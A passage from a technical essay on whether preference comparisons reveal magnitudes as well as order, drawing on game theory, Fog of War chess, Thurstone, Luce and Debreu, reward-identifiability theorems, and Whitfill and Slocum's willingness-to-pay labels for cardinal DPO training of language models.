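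Annotators also have to know the odds and judge the decision rather than its result. Someone who watches a person buy a lottery ticket and win may well prefer that recording, even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and how the researchers ask. In their experiment, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. But the participants judged a delivery task that involved no chance, so the experiment does not show how people compare gambles.

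Magnitudes can also matter without chance, if rewards add up over several steps. Another of Knox and colleagues' counterexamples works this way. Suppose a robot can finish a job in one step with a reward of −4, or in two steps with a reward of −1 each. The two steps are better, with a total reward of −2. If their rewards were −3 each, an annotator comparing single steps would still prefer either of them to the −4 step, but their total would be −6, so the single step would be better.

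Even adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best course of action. A robot that loses a point for each step has a reason to reach its goal quickly, but if it gains a point for each step instead, it has a reason never to arrive. Positive affine transformations are harmless when applied to the values of whole outcomes, but adding a constant to each step is not such a transformation, because it adds more to a long route than to a short one.

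### Random choices against an opponent

Hidden information makes averages necessary even in games without dice. Suppose two players each choose in secret, and one wins what the other loses. The table gives the first player's winnings.

| First player's choice | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

If the first player always plays top, an opponent who knows this plays right, and the first player gets 0. Always playing bottom is no better. The solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the first player plays top with probability p, the average winnings are 2p against left and 1 − p against right. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

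2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3

This guarantees the first player an average of 2/3, whatever the opponent does.

If the 2 is replaced with 8, the four payoffs stay in the same order, but the equation becomes 8p = 1 − p, so the first player should play top only 1/9 of the time. The first player goes for the bigger prize less often because the opponent has more reason to guard against it. Playing top 1/3 of the time, as in the original game, would now guarantee only 0.67 instead of 0.89, while playing it 1/9 of the time in the original game would guarantee just 0.22 instead of 0.67.

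For any top-left payoff a greater than 1, the first player should play top with probability p = 1/(1 + a). The order of the payoffs therefore establishes only that p is less than 1/2. Positive affine transformations of the payoffs do not change p. For example, multiplying the original payoffs by 3 and adding 5 gives 11, 5, 5 and 8, and p is still 1/3.

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has optimal mixed strategies. He ranked mixed strategies by their average payoffs, so the payoffs have to be numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. The utility theory in his 1944 book with Morgenstern provides such numbers. When both players choose at random, the result is a lottery over outcomes, and a player whose preferences satisfy the theory's axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility.

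In some games, only the order of the payoffs matters. If each player's single choice is best against the other's, neither gains by switching, and a monotone transformation of the payoffs does not change that. This does not extend to Nash equilibria in general, which are sets of strategies, possibly mixed, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) consider transformations that replace each payoff with a new one that depends only on the old payoff, the player and the outcome. They prove that only positive affine transformations preserve the equilibria of every game. The constant added may vary with the other players' choices, since a player cannot influence those.

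Hidden information can also leave a player unsure what the current position is. UMass' *Adversarial Search Continued* (2011), a set of course slides, describes a simple way to choose a move in this case. The player considers every position the opponent's pieces or cards could be in, works out the minimax value of each move in each position, and picks the move with the highest average value.

Suppose the opponent's queen is hidden and equally likely to be on either of two squares. A cautious move is worth 4 in both cases, while a bold move is worth 9 if the queen is on the first square and 1 if it is on the second. The bold move is better on average, by 5 to 4. If the 9 were a 6, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the bold move would average 3.5 and the cautious move would be better. The order is therefore not enough to choose a move, because the player has to make the same move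 in both cases. If the player could see the queen, the order would be enough, since the bold move is better in the first case and worse in the second.

This method treats the rest of the game as if everyone will see everything, so it assigns no value to gathering information or bluffing. Strong programs for such games instead look for mixed strategies across all the positions that either player might consider possible.

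### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. They win by capturing the king and don't have to announce check. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that beat the world's top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average. On each turn, it builds a tree of possible continuations from a sample of a few hundred of these positions and looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium. It cannot search to the end of the game, so it takes the values at the ends of the tree from Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess that measures an advantage in pawns.

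Before averaging those scores, Obscuro converts each score of x pawns into tanh(x/6), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The conversion comes from *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021).

| Stockfish's score in pawns | Converted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.96 |
| 18 | 0.995 |

The first pawn adds 0.17, but the six pawns between 12 and 18 add only about 0.03 in total, because a player who is 12 pawns ahead will almost certainly win anyway. The conversion would not affect ordinary minimax search, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Here it can change the move. Suppose the choice is between a certain lead of 3 pawns and an even chance of leading by 12 or trailing by 3. The gamble has the higher average in pawns, 4.5 against 3, but the lower average in converted values, 0.25 against 0.46.

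Results from ordinary chess support a curve of this shape. Notes from the University at Buffalo plot engine scores against actual results for more than 100,000 positions from games between players of similar strength. The average result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, follows a logistic curve almost exactly. The tanh curve is a logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1, a positive affine transformation. A converted score is therefore roughly an expected result, and a player who wants to win should average expected results.

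The magnitudes are still approximate. Zhang and Sandholm treated the 6 in the formula as an adjustable setting, and Stockfish judges positions as if both players could see the whole board. To test how much the evaluation function matters, they replaced Stockfish with a simple formula based on the pieces and the number of visible squares. Full Obscuro scored 82% against this version over 1,000 games. The replacement changed both the order of positions and the distances between them, so the test does not isolate the effect of the distances.

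Obscuro's play resembles the small game above in some ways. After one common opening, White can attack Black's king with the queen or attack a pawn with a knight. Black cannot see which White has chosen, and no reply defends against both. White's best strategy is usually to attack the pawn and occasionally to attack the king, so White tries for the larger payoff less often, as in the game with the payoff of 8. This strategy gains White almost a full pawn on average.

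In an endgame that Zhang and Sandholm describe, White is slightly behind but can give up a rook for a 50% chance of capturing the king at once. If the attack fails, White is much further behind. Zhang and Sandholm think the sacrifice is probably best against a perfect opponent. Against a weak one, White would probably win without the sacrifice, so it might be better not to make it. White can't decide whether to sacrifice the rook just by knowing that winning is better than being slightly behind, and that being slightly behind is better than being far behind.

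However, Obscuro does not follow its calculated probabilities exactly. It chooses at random among at most three moves, and plays only the most probable one unless its search indicates that choosing at random is safe. With these restrictions, it scored 70% against a version without them. Its search only roughly estimates the ideal probabilities, and excluding the less likely moves removes some of the errors.

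### When the order is enough

Chance does not always make magnitudes necessary. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and write u(A), u(B) and u(C) for their values. Any lottery over the three has an expected utility of

u(C) + (u(B) − u(C)) × P(B or better) + (u(A) − u(B)) × P(A)

A lottery's expected utility is the value of the worst outcome plus the sum of the gaps in value between neighboring outcomes, each multiplied by the chance of getting past it. Any values that respect the ranking make these gaps positive. So if one lottery has a better chance than another of getting past every gap, it has the higher expected utility whatever the sizes of the gaps. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance.

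For example, suppose one lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The first has a better chance of A (50% against 30%) and of at least B (80% against 70%), so people can prefer the first lottery without knowing where B lies between A and C.

The sizes of the gaps matter when the thresholds favor different actions. In Knox and colleagues' example, the safe action always avoids the loss, while the risky action avoids it only half the time but is the only one that can win. The formula compares half of the lower gap, which is 10, with half of the upper gap, which is 11 or 9.

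Order can also be enough if one gap is far larger than the others. If C is a catastrophe and the difference between A and B is trivial, a sensible rule is to minimise the chance of C first and consider A and B only to break ties. This rule needs no exact values, but it does need the gap to be large enough for the probabilities involved. Suppose the gap between B and C is K times the gap between A and B, and a gamble gives C with probability q and A otherwise. B is better than the gamble exactly when

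K > (1 − q)/q

K has to be more than 99 if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and more than 999,999 if it is one in a million. Calling a gap extreme is therefore a rough claim about its magnitude, and how rough it can be depends on the odds. A gap large enough for every possible q would have to be infinite, which the continuity axiom rules out.

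## The case that choice frequencies already contain magnitudes

People who face the same two options repeatedly do not always choose the same one, and they are less consistent when the options are close in value. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may still order coffee four times out of ten, but will almost never order vinegar. If such errors become rarer as the gap in value grows, their rate measures the gap. Comparisons of sure outcomes could then supply magnitudes without lotteries or a scoring system.

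Mainstream economics long rejected the idea that choices contain magnitudes. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe a doctrine from the first half of the twentieth century that a choice shows only which option a person ranks higher. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that acts of choice could not express how strongly people prefer things, and that only introspection could support such comparisons. This is true of a single choice, but the frequency with which a person chooses one option over another can be 60% or 90% while the ranking stays the same.

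### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 90% of trials and B beats C in 60%. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithms are 2.197 and 0.405. In the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds are the leads in score. A therefore leads C by their sum, about 2.60, and the model predicts that A beats C in

1 / (1 + e^−2.60) = 93.1%

of trials. We can get the same figure by multiplying the odds, since 9 × 1.5 gives 13.5 to 1. The prediction is a real test, because the first two frequencies do not force the third. If A beat C in 85% of a very large number of trials, or in 99%, no set of Bradley–Terry scores would fit all three pairs.

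On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B is at 0.405/2.60, or 0.156. If the same scale applies to the person's choices under risk, which is a further assumption, a gamble between A and C is better than B when A's chance exceeds 15.6%.

Measuring B's position precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 trials of A against B and 100 of B against C, the standard error of B's position is about 0.07, so any position from 0.02 to 0.29 would be plausible. With 10,000 trials of each pair, the standard error falls to 0.007.

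### The noise level

Some people are more consistent than others. To allow for this, we can write the model as

P(a beats b) = σ(β × (u(a) − u(b)))

where σ is the logistic function, u is the person's value for each option, and β is a positive number that is higher for more consistent people. The frequencies reveal only the product of β and the gap in value. A lead of 2.197 could mean a large gap and a careless person, or a small gap and a careful one.

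For one person, not knowing β does not matter as long as it is the same for every pair. If β doubles while the values stay the same, the log-odds double to 4.394 and 0.811, so the person now chooses A over B in 98.8% of trials and B over C in 69.2%. B's position is 0.811/5.21, which is still 0.156. An unknown β multiplies all the values by the same positive number, which changes only their unit, and the unit of cardinal value is arbitrary anyway.

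Pooling choices from people with different noise levels causes an error in the estimated values. If half the trials come from the first person and half from the more consistent one, A beats B in 94.4% of them and B beats C in 64.6%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two frequencies puts B at 0.176, although its value is 0.156 for both people.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to get distances from choice frequencies in the 1920s. He supposed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever item makes the better impression at the time. The law in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives the distance between two items' typical values as

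S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them. x is the share of wins converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for an item that wins half the time and 1.28 for one that wins 90% of the time.

If every item has the same spread and the impressions are uncorrelated, the square root is the same for all pairs and serves as the unit. Thurstone called this Case V. The distances are then the values of x, and the method differs from Bradley–Terry only in using a bell curve instead of the logistic curve.

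Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) that equal choice frequencies can be misleading when spreads are unequal. Suppose B's spread is 1.5 times C's, and A's is 1.5 times B's. Suppose also that B's typical value exceeds C's by C's spread, and A's exceeds B's by B's spread. Then B beats C in 71% of trials, and A beats B equally often, but the gap between A and B is 1.5 times the gap between B and C. On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, B is at 0.4, but Case V gives 0.5.

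The mistake barely shows in the third pair, where A beats C in 84.5% of trials and Case V predicts 86.6%. Three items are too few to estimate the spreads as well as the values. Even without correlations, there are four unknowns (three values and three spreads, less an arbitrary zero and unit) and only three frequencies. Four items give six unknowns and six frequencies, so we need at least five items to have frequencies left over for testing the model. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) later offered a criterion for deciding whether a dataset justifies assuming equal spreads.

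The correlation matters most when two options are nearly the same. Two answers might be identical except for a typing error in one. A reader who likes one will like the other, so impressions of the two are highly correlated. If the spreads are equal and r is 0.99, the difference between the impressions has a tenth of the spread it would have with r = 0, so a gap in value a tenth as large produces the same share of wins. Readers may therefore almost always prefer the clean answer even though the error hardly matters to them. A model that ignores the correlation would interpret that preference as a large difference in value.

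Thurstone meant the method for values as well as sensations. In *The Measurement of Value* (1959), he describes the spread as a measure of an item's subjective ambiguity and reports using the law to measure how serious people think various offences are.

### Luce's choice axiom

Thurstone assumed a particular distribution of errors. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead derived the Bradley–Terry formula from a condition on choices. As Fang and colleagues state it, his choice axiom is that the relative likelihood of choosing one option over another does not depend on which other options are available.

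Suppose a person chooses among A, B and C with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). By the axiom, the odds of A against B are p(A)/p(B) even when C is unavailable, so in a choice between only A and B, A wins with probability

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the three-way probabilities as strengths. The odds also multiply, because p(A)/p(C) is the product of p(A)/p(B) and p(B)/p(C). In the example, the strengths are in the ratio 13.5 to 1.5 to 1, so a second test of the model is whether a person offered all three options chooses A 84.4% of the time, B 9.4% and C 6.3%.

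The axiom tends to fail when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter has no reason to prefer either colour, so the axiom implies that all three options each have probability one third. In practice, the commuter would probably still drive about half the time and divide the rest between the two buses.

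Luce's formula can also be interpreted like Thurstone's, as the result of random error in each option's value. It holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

### Debreu's theorem

Gerard Debreu showed in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that choice frequencies can determine a cardinal scale without any formula for the noise. His result requires two conditions, which Ryan (2015) restates in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*. P(a, b) is the frequency with which a person chooses a over b.

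The quadruple condition says that if P(a, b) is at least P(c, d), then P(a, c) is at least P(b, d). This must be true if higher frequencies always mean larger gaps in u. If u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides shows that u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d).

The other condition, solvability, requires the set of options to have no gaps. If the person chooses a over b at least 70% of the time and a over c at most 70% of the time, there must be some option d for which the person chooses a over d exactly 70% of the time. The same must hold for every frequency strictly between 0% and 100%.

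Under these conditions, there is a function u such that P(a, b) is at least P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, note that any such function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so the scale is cardinal.

If an option M loses to A as often as it beats C, the two gaps must be equal, so M is at 0.5. The same test can find the option halfway between M and C, at 0.25, and then the one halfway between that option and C, at 0.125. If B usually loses to the option at 0.25 and usually beats the one at 0.125, it lies between them. Further midpoints narrow the range, much as the changing probabilities did in the standard gamble. This method works without assuming a logistic curve or a bell curve.

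With only three options, there are no midpoints to compare. Davidson and Marschak consider the case where A beats C most often, A beats B less often and B beats C least often. The gap between A and B is then larger than the gap between B and C, so B must be somewhere in the lower half of the scale. In the worked example, the order of the three frequencies only places B between 0 and 0.5, and the more exact figure of 0.156 comes from the logistic formula.

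The method also breaks down when people never err. Davidson and Marschak note that a person always chooses six cents over five, and always chooses thousands of dollars over nothing. Both frequencies are 100%, so the rule would make the two gaps in value equal, which is absurd. They quote an old maxim from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, that differences noticed equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never".

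A ceiling below 100% causes the same problem. Ryan gives an example in which choice frequencies rise with the gap in value until they reach 75% and then stop. The person still has a consistent ranking, but no function satisfies Debreu's rule, because gaps of different sizes produce the same frequency.

### What each kind of comparison determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. A program moves through an environment step by step, and the reward function assigns a number to each possible step. A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps, and a fragment is a finite part of one. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1.

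Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data R would produce in unlimited quantity. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of such data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The source therefore divides all reward functions into groups whose members are indistinguishable, and they call this division the source's invariance partition.

An application, such as finding the best course of action, is also a function of the reward. Call it g. The data are sufficient for the application if

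f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. It is then harmless to learn the wrong member of a group, because every member leads to the same result. The same test compares two sources. If it holds when g is another source of data, f is at least as informative as g.

Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. One such change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a complete trajectory, the additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state). If Φ equals k in every starting state, every return falls by k, so the gaps between returns stay the same.

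Their Theorems 3.8 to 3.12 cover Boltzmann-noisy, noiseless and lottery comparisons. In Boltzmann-noisy comparisons, the chance that a person prefers one trajectory to another is the logistic function of β times the difference in their returns, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In lottery comparisons, people compare probability distributions over trajectories by their average return. The table leaves out the rewards of steps that could never appear in the data.

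| Theorem | Comparisons | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Boltzmann-noisy, between fragments | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Boltzmann-noisy, between complete trajectories | A constant added to all returns |
| 3.10 | Noiseless, between fragments | At least the unit of reward; at most everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| 3.11 | Noiseless, between complete trajectories | At least the unit and a constant added to all returns; in some environments, more |
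| 3.12 | Between lotteries over complete trajectories | The unit and a constant added to all returns |

The proof of Theorem 3.8 compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If people prefer the step with probability P, its reward is

R = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

Repeating this for every possible step gives the whole reward function. If we don't know β, we still know every reward up to one common factor. In Theorem 3.9, every trajectory must begin in a starting state and run to completion, so there is no empty fragment to serve as zero. We can find how much better or worse each trajectory is than one chosen trajectory, but not the chosen trajectory's own return.

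Theorem 3.10 gives a range because the answer depends on the environment. In one of the paper's examples, a program can repeatedly choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. An annotator who never errs reports a tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another example, the first step has a positive reward and every later step has zero reward, so any positive number for the first step produces the same comparisons. Noiseless data can therefore reveal magnitudes when rewards add up over time and produce informative ties, but not in general.

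Theorem 3.12 restates the von Neumann–Morgenstern result for returns. Comparing it with Theorem 3.9 shows that noisy comparisons of sure trajectories determine everything that preferences between lotteries determine, and also the unit. The unit comes from knowing β, so if β is unknown, the two sources determine the same things. However, the theorems assume without proof that the returns that govern people's errors are the ones people average when they compare lotteries.

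In a fixed environment, Boltzmann-noisy comparisons are enough to find the best course of action. Without noise, comparisons can fail to identify it when chance is involved, as Knox and colleagues showed using a choice between safe and risky actions.

### Why noisy data can say more

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. We can always recover the noiseless answers from noisy frequencies by checking which option wins more than half the time. The noiseless answers aren't enough to recover the frequencies, because a person who makes no mistakes picks the preferred option 100% of the time, however large the gap in value is.

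Suppose the two people who put B at 0.7 and 0.3 now choose with Boltzmann noise and β = 4. The person with B at 0.7 chooses A over B 77% of the time and B over C 94% of the time. The person with B at 0.3 chooses A over B 94% of the time and B over C 77% of the time. A few hundred comparisons would be enough to tell them apart.

The noise helps only because it depends on the gap in value. If people pressed the wrong button in 10% of trials, whatever the options, they would choose A over B, B over C and A over C in 90% of trials each. From these frequencies we could again infer only the ranking. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two pairs would put B at 0.5, but it would also predict that people choose A over C in 98.8% of trials, which the observed 90% would contradict.

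Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on unlimited data. They add that many other kinds of noise do not reveal cardinal information in this way, and that real people are unlikely to follow the assumed model exactly.

The size of the problem depends on which other kind of noise is present. The table shows fits to the original frequencies, 90% for A over B and 60% for B over C, under four assumptions about the noise. Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's Case V. Cauchy noise has a similar shape but produces very large errors much more often. With linear noise, the frequency rises in a straight line from 50% to 100% as the gap grows.

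| Noise | Gap from B to A | Gap from C to B | Predicted wins for A over C | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.197 | 0.405 | 93.1% | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 1.282 | 0.253 | 93.8% | 0.165 |
| Cauchy | 3.078 | 0.325 | 90.9% | 0.095 |
| Linear | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.2 |

The gaps are in different units, so only the last two columns are comparable. Switching from logistic to Gaussian noise raises the threshold for the gamble only from 15.6% to 16.5%, which would seldom change a decision. But even if we knew the first two frequencies exactly, we would need about 6,000 comparisons of A with C to tell the two models' predictions of 93.1% and 93.8% apart with reasonable confidence.

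The choice of curve matters more when frequencies are lopsided. If A beat B in 99.9% of trials instead of 90%, B's value would be 0.055 under logistic noise and 0.076 under Gaussian noise, which is more than a third higher. Comparisons between a harmful answer and a good one may well be this lopsided, and misjudging the size of that gap could be damaging.

The third frequency can rule out a particular curve but can't show which curve is right. For example, if A beats C in 93.1% of trials, the logistic curve fits all three frequencies, but so do other increasing curves that put B anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Narrowing this range requires more options, as in Debreu's theorem, or an independent reason to believe in a particular curve.

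### Scores or strengths

Even if the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, we would still have to choose a scale. Baccelli and Mongin call a scale relatively cardinal if it is unique up to a positive affine transformation only once we have chosen a form of representation. They use the term for von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is unique in this way as long as we represent preferences by averages.

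The Bradley–Terry model can represent the same frequencies by differences in scores or by ratios of strengths. The scores put B at 0.156, while the strengths, which are 13.5, 1.5 and 1, put it at 0.5/12.5, or 0.04. The gamble is therefore better than B once A's chance exceeds 15.6% if scores are the right quantity to average, or 4% if strengths are. Scores and strengths give identical predictions for every comparison of sure outcomes, so these comparisons cannot show which to average, if either. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reprinted in 1983) likewise treats random choice and choice between lotteries as separate situations, although it uses the same mathematical result for both.

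Comparisons that include lotteries can connect choice frequencies to expected utility. Ryan discusses a theorem by the economist John Dagsvik that adds conditions to Debreu's. The main one, strong independence, requires that if a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, this still holds after we mix each of the four with the same fifth lottery in the same proportions. Under Dagsvik's conditions, the scale whose differences determine choice frequencies is also an expected utility scale. Ryan proves that the quadruple condition can be replaced by a weaker one: if a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices.

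If Dagsvik's conditions hold and the noise is logistic, the person in the example should choose B and the gamble equally often when A's chance is 15.6%. At 4%, they should choose B about 57% of the time.

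## The case for asking people how much better

Choice frequencies show how much better one response is than another only if people's errors follow a known pattern. A more direct method is to ask people how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers of language models need such answers because every model involves trade-offs. Training that corrects a factual error in one response may make another response clumsier, and developers can't tell whether the change is worth making just from knowing which responses people preferred.

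### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as a collection of lotteries over responses, one for each prompt (the text a user gives the model). Developers choose from a limited set of feasible models. The person they want to please has preferences between whole models, but the ordinal data show only which responses that person prefers for each prompt.

They prove that no method using only these data can always choose the model the person likes best. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the safe dose of a medicine and the other for a birthday poem. The first model gives the correct dose and a dull poem, while the second gives a slightly wrong dose and a lovely poem.

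A pharmacist and a greeting-card writer both prefer a correct dose to a wrong one and a lovely poem to a dull one, so they give identical answers to every comparison. But the pharmacist prefers the model that is better at doses, and the card writer prefers the one that is better at poems. A method that uses only their answers to the comparisons must choose the same model for both, so it is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two people would agree on those too.

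The theorem depends on the trade-off. If a feasible model gave the best response to every prompt, a ranking would be enough to identify it. Best-of-n selection also avoids the problem, because choosing a better poem for one user does not change the dose that another user sees. Training does face the trade-off, because it adjusts a single model that has to respond to both users.

### The exchange rate between prompts

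Whitfill and Slocum also prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for language models. If a person's preferences between models satisfy the four axioms, there are values r(x, y) for each response y to each prompt x such that the person ranks models by

V = sum over all x and y of P(y given x) × r(x, y)

where P(y given x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The same preferences allow other values r′ only if

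r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

Each prompt can have its own constant b(x), because every model responds to every prompt and the constant adds the same amount to each model's value. But all prompts must share the multiplier a. Doubling the values for the poem alone would double its weight relative to the dose, and could change which model is best.

Standard gambles within a single prompt cannot reveal this common unit. Suppose the lovely poem is worth k more than the dull one, and a decent poem is seven tenths of the way up. A person choosing between the decent poem and a gamble that gives the lovely poem with probability p, and the dull one otherwise, compares 0.7k with pk. The k cancels, so the answer is the same whether poems matter a lot or hardly at all. Gambles on doses have the same limitation. Together, the two sets of gambles show where each response lies between the best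 and the worst for its own prompt, but not how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on the other.

A gamble that spans both prompts can reveal the exchange rate between them. Suppose a person currently gets the wrong dose and the dull poem, and can have either the lovely poem for certain or the correct dose with probability p. If they find the two offers equally attractive at p = 0.2, correcting the dose is worth five times as much to them as improving the poem. Comparing whole models also gives information about the exchange rate, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two commercial models.

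How often each prompt comes up also matters. If users ask for ten poems for every dose, the better poems are worth twice as much in total as the correct dose, even if one correct dose is worth five better poems.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit. Their annotators rank the responses to a prompt and then state their willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Someone who would pay $5 for the correct dose and $1 for the lovely poem has stated an exchange rate of five to one between the two improvements, without considering a gamble or comparing two models.

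Turning these amounts into values requires an assumption that economists call quasi-linearity: an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent and whatever responses they receive. If a person would pay m dollars to replace response y with y′, the difference in value is then m. A reward model can learn these differences by minimising the squared error

loss = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − m)²

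The squared error is lowest when the lead is exactly m, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss on a single choice keeps falling as the lead grows. If several labels for a pair disagree, the best lead is their average, so random errors tend to cancel out. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough accurate labels of this kind identify the best feasible model.

The assumption also connects stated amounts to decisions under risk. Suppose someone would pay $7 to replace a harmful response with a decent one, and $3 more to replace the decent one with a brilliant one. The decent response is then at 0.7 on a scale from harmful to brilliant, so it is better than a coin toss between the other two. This follows only if the person states the amounts correctly and is risk-neutral over sums of that size.

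The dataset contains 25,000 judgments from five annotators, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers who had labelled language model responses before. They earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for accuracy. For some labels, the researchers asked them to value improvements relative to a reference improvement, set to 1, instead of in money. Each pair used in training had only one annotator. On a small separate set judged by several annotators, agreement was about 67%.

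### Three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum tested the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Their cardinal version, CDPO, trains these implicit rewards on the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

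In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. Each method could adjust only the weight on one model in a mixture of the two. The researchers counted a method as correct if it put more weight on a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other.

If each model always gives the same response to a given prompt, DPO amounts to a majority vote in this experiment. A model that wins two prompts by $1 each and loses the third by $10 still gets more weight than the other model. Fitting the dollar amounts by squared error adds them up instead, which favours the other model by $8.

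CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was correct 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These percentages imply that CDPO alone was right in 32 cases, DPO alone in 4, and both in 12, since both choices count as correct when the annotator is indifferent. The advantage is clear, though a simple count of wins was already right five times out of six. Whitfill and Slocum say that they piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

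The second experiment used simulated preferences and ordinary training. A reward model supplied the "true" values of paired responses from a large public dataset. CDPO learned from the exact difference in reward for each pair, while DPO learned only which response had the higher reward. The researchers used each method to train Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, and then scored the trained models' responses with the same reward model.

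CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, on a scale where the original model scored 0. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods ordered pairs about equally well when the difference in reward was small, but CDPO did better on larger differences. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if developers could afford only a tenth as many. But the experiment compared cardinal labels free of human error with the least informative kind of ordinal labels, which contained no noise from which DPO could have inferred magnitudes.

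The third experiment trained the same model on the real willingness-to-pay labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, rated how important each difference was and classified it as a difference of substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
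| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO gave the preferred response only slightly more often than DPO, but it did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which is the trade a useful exchange rate should produce. On Arena-Hard, an automated test in which a language model judges responses to difficult prompts, Whitfill and Slocum report almost 55% more wins for CDPO. However, the gain is 2.1 percentage points from a very low base, and they give no margin of error. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

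The results also depend heavily on the multiplier in DPO's reward formula, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO gave the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time. When weighted by willingness to pay, the results favored CDPO at all three settings, but its lead ranged from about 4 to 28 points, so we can be more confident that CDPO does better than about how much better it does.

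### Whether choice frequencies could supply the exchange rate

The theorem assumes that the data contain only the direction of each preference. If people's errors follow the logistic curve with the same noise level for every prompt, choice frequencies also reveal the exchange rate. Suppose people choose the correct dose 95% of the time and the lovely poem 64% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.58, so the difference in value between the two doses is about five times the difference between the two poems.

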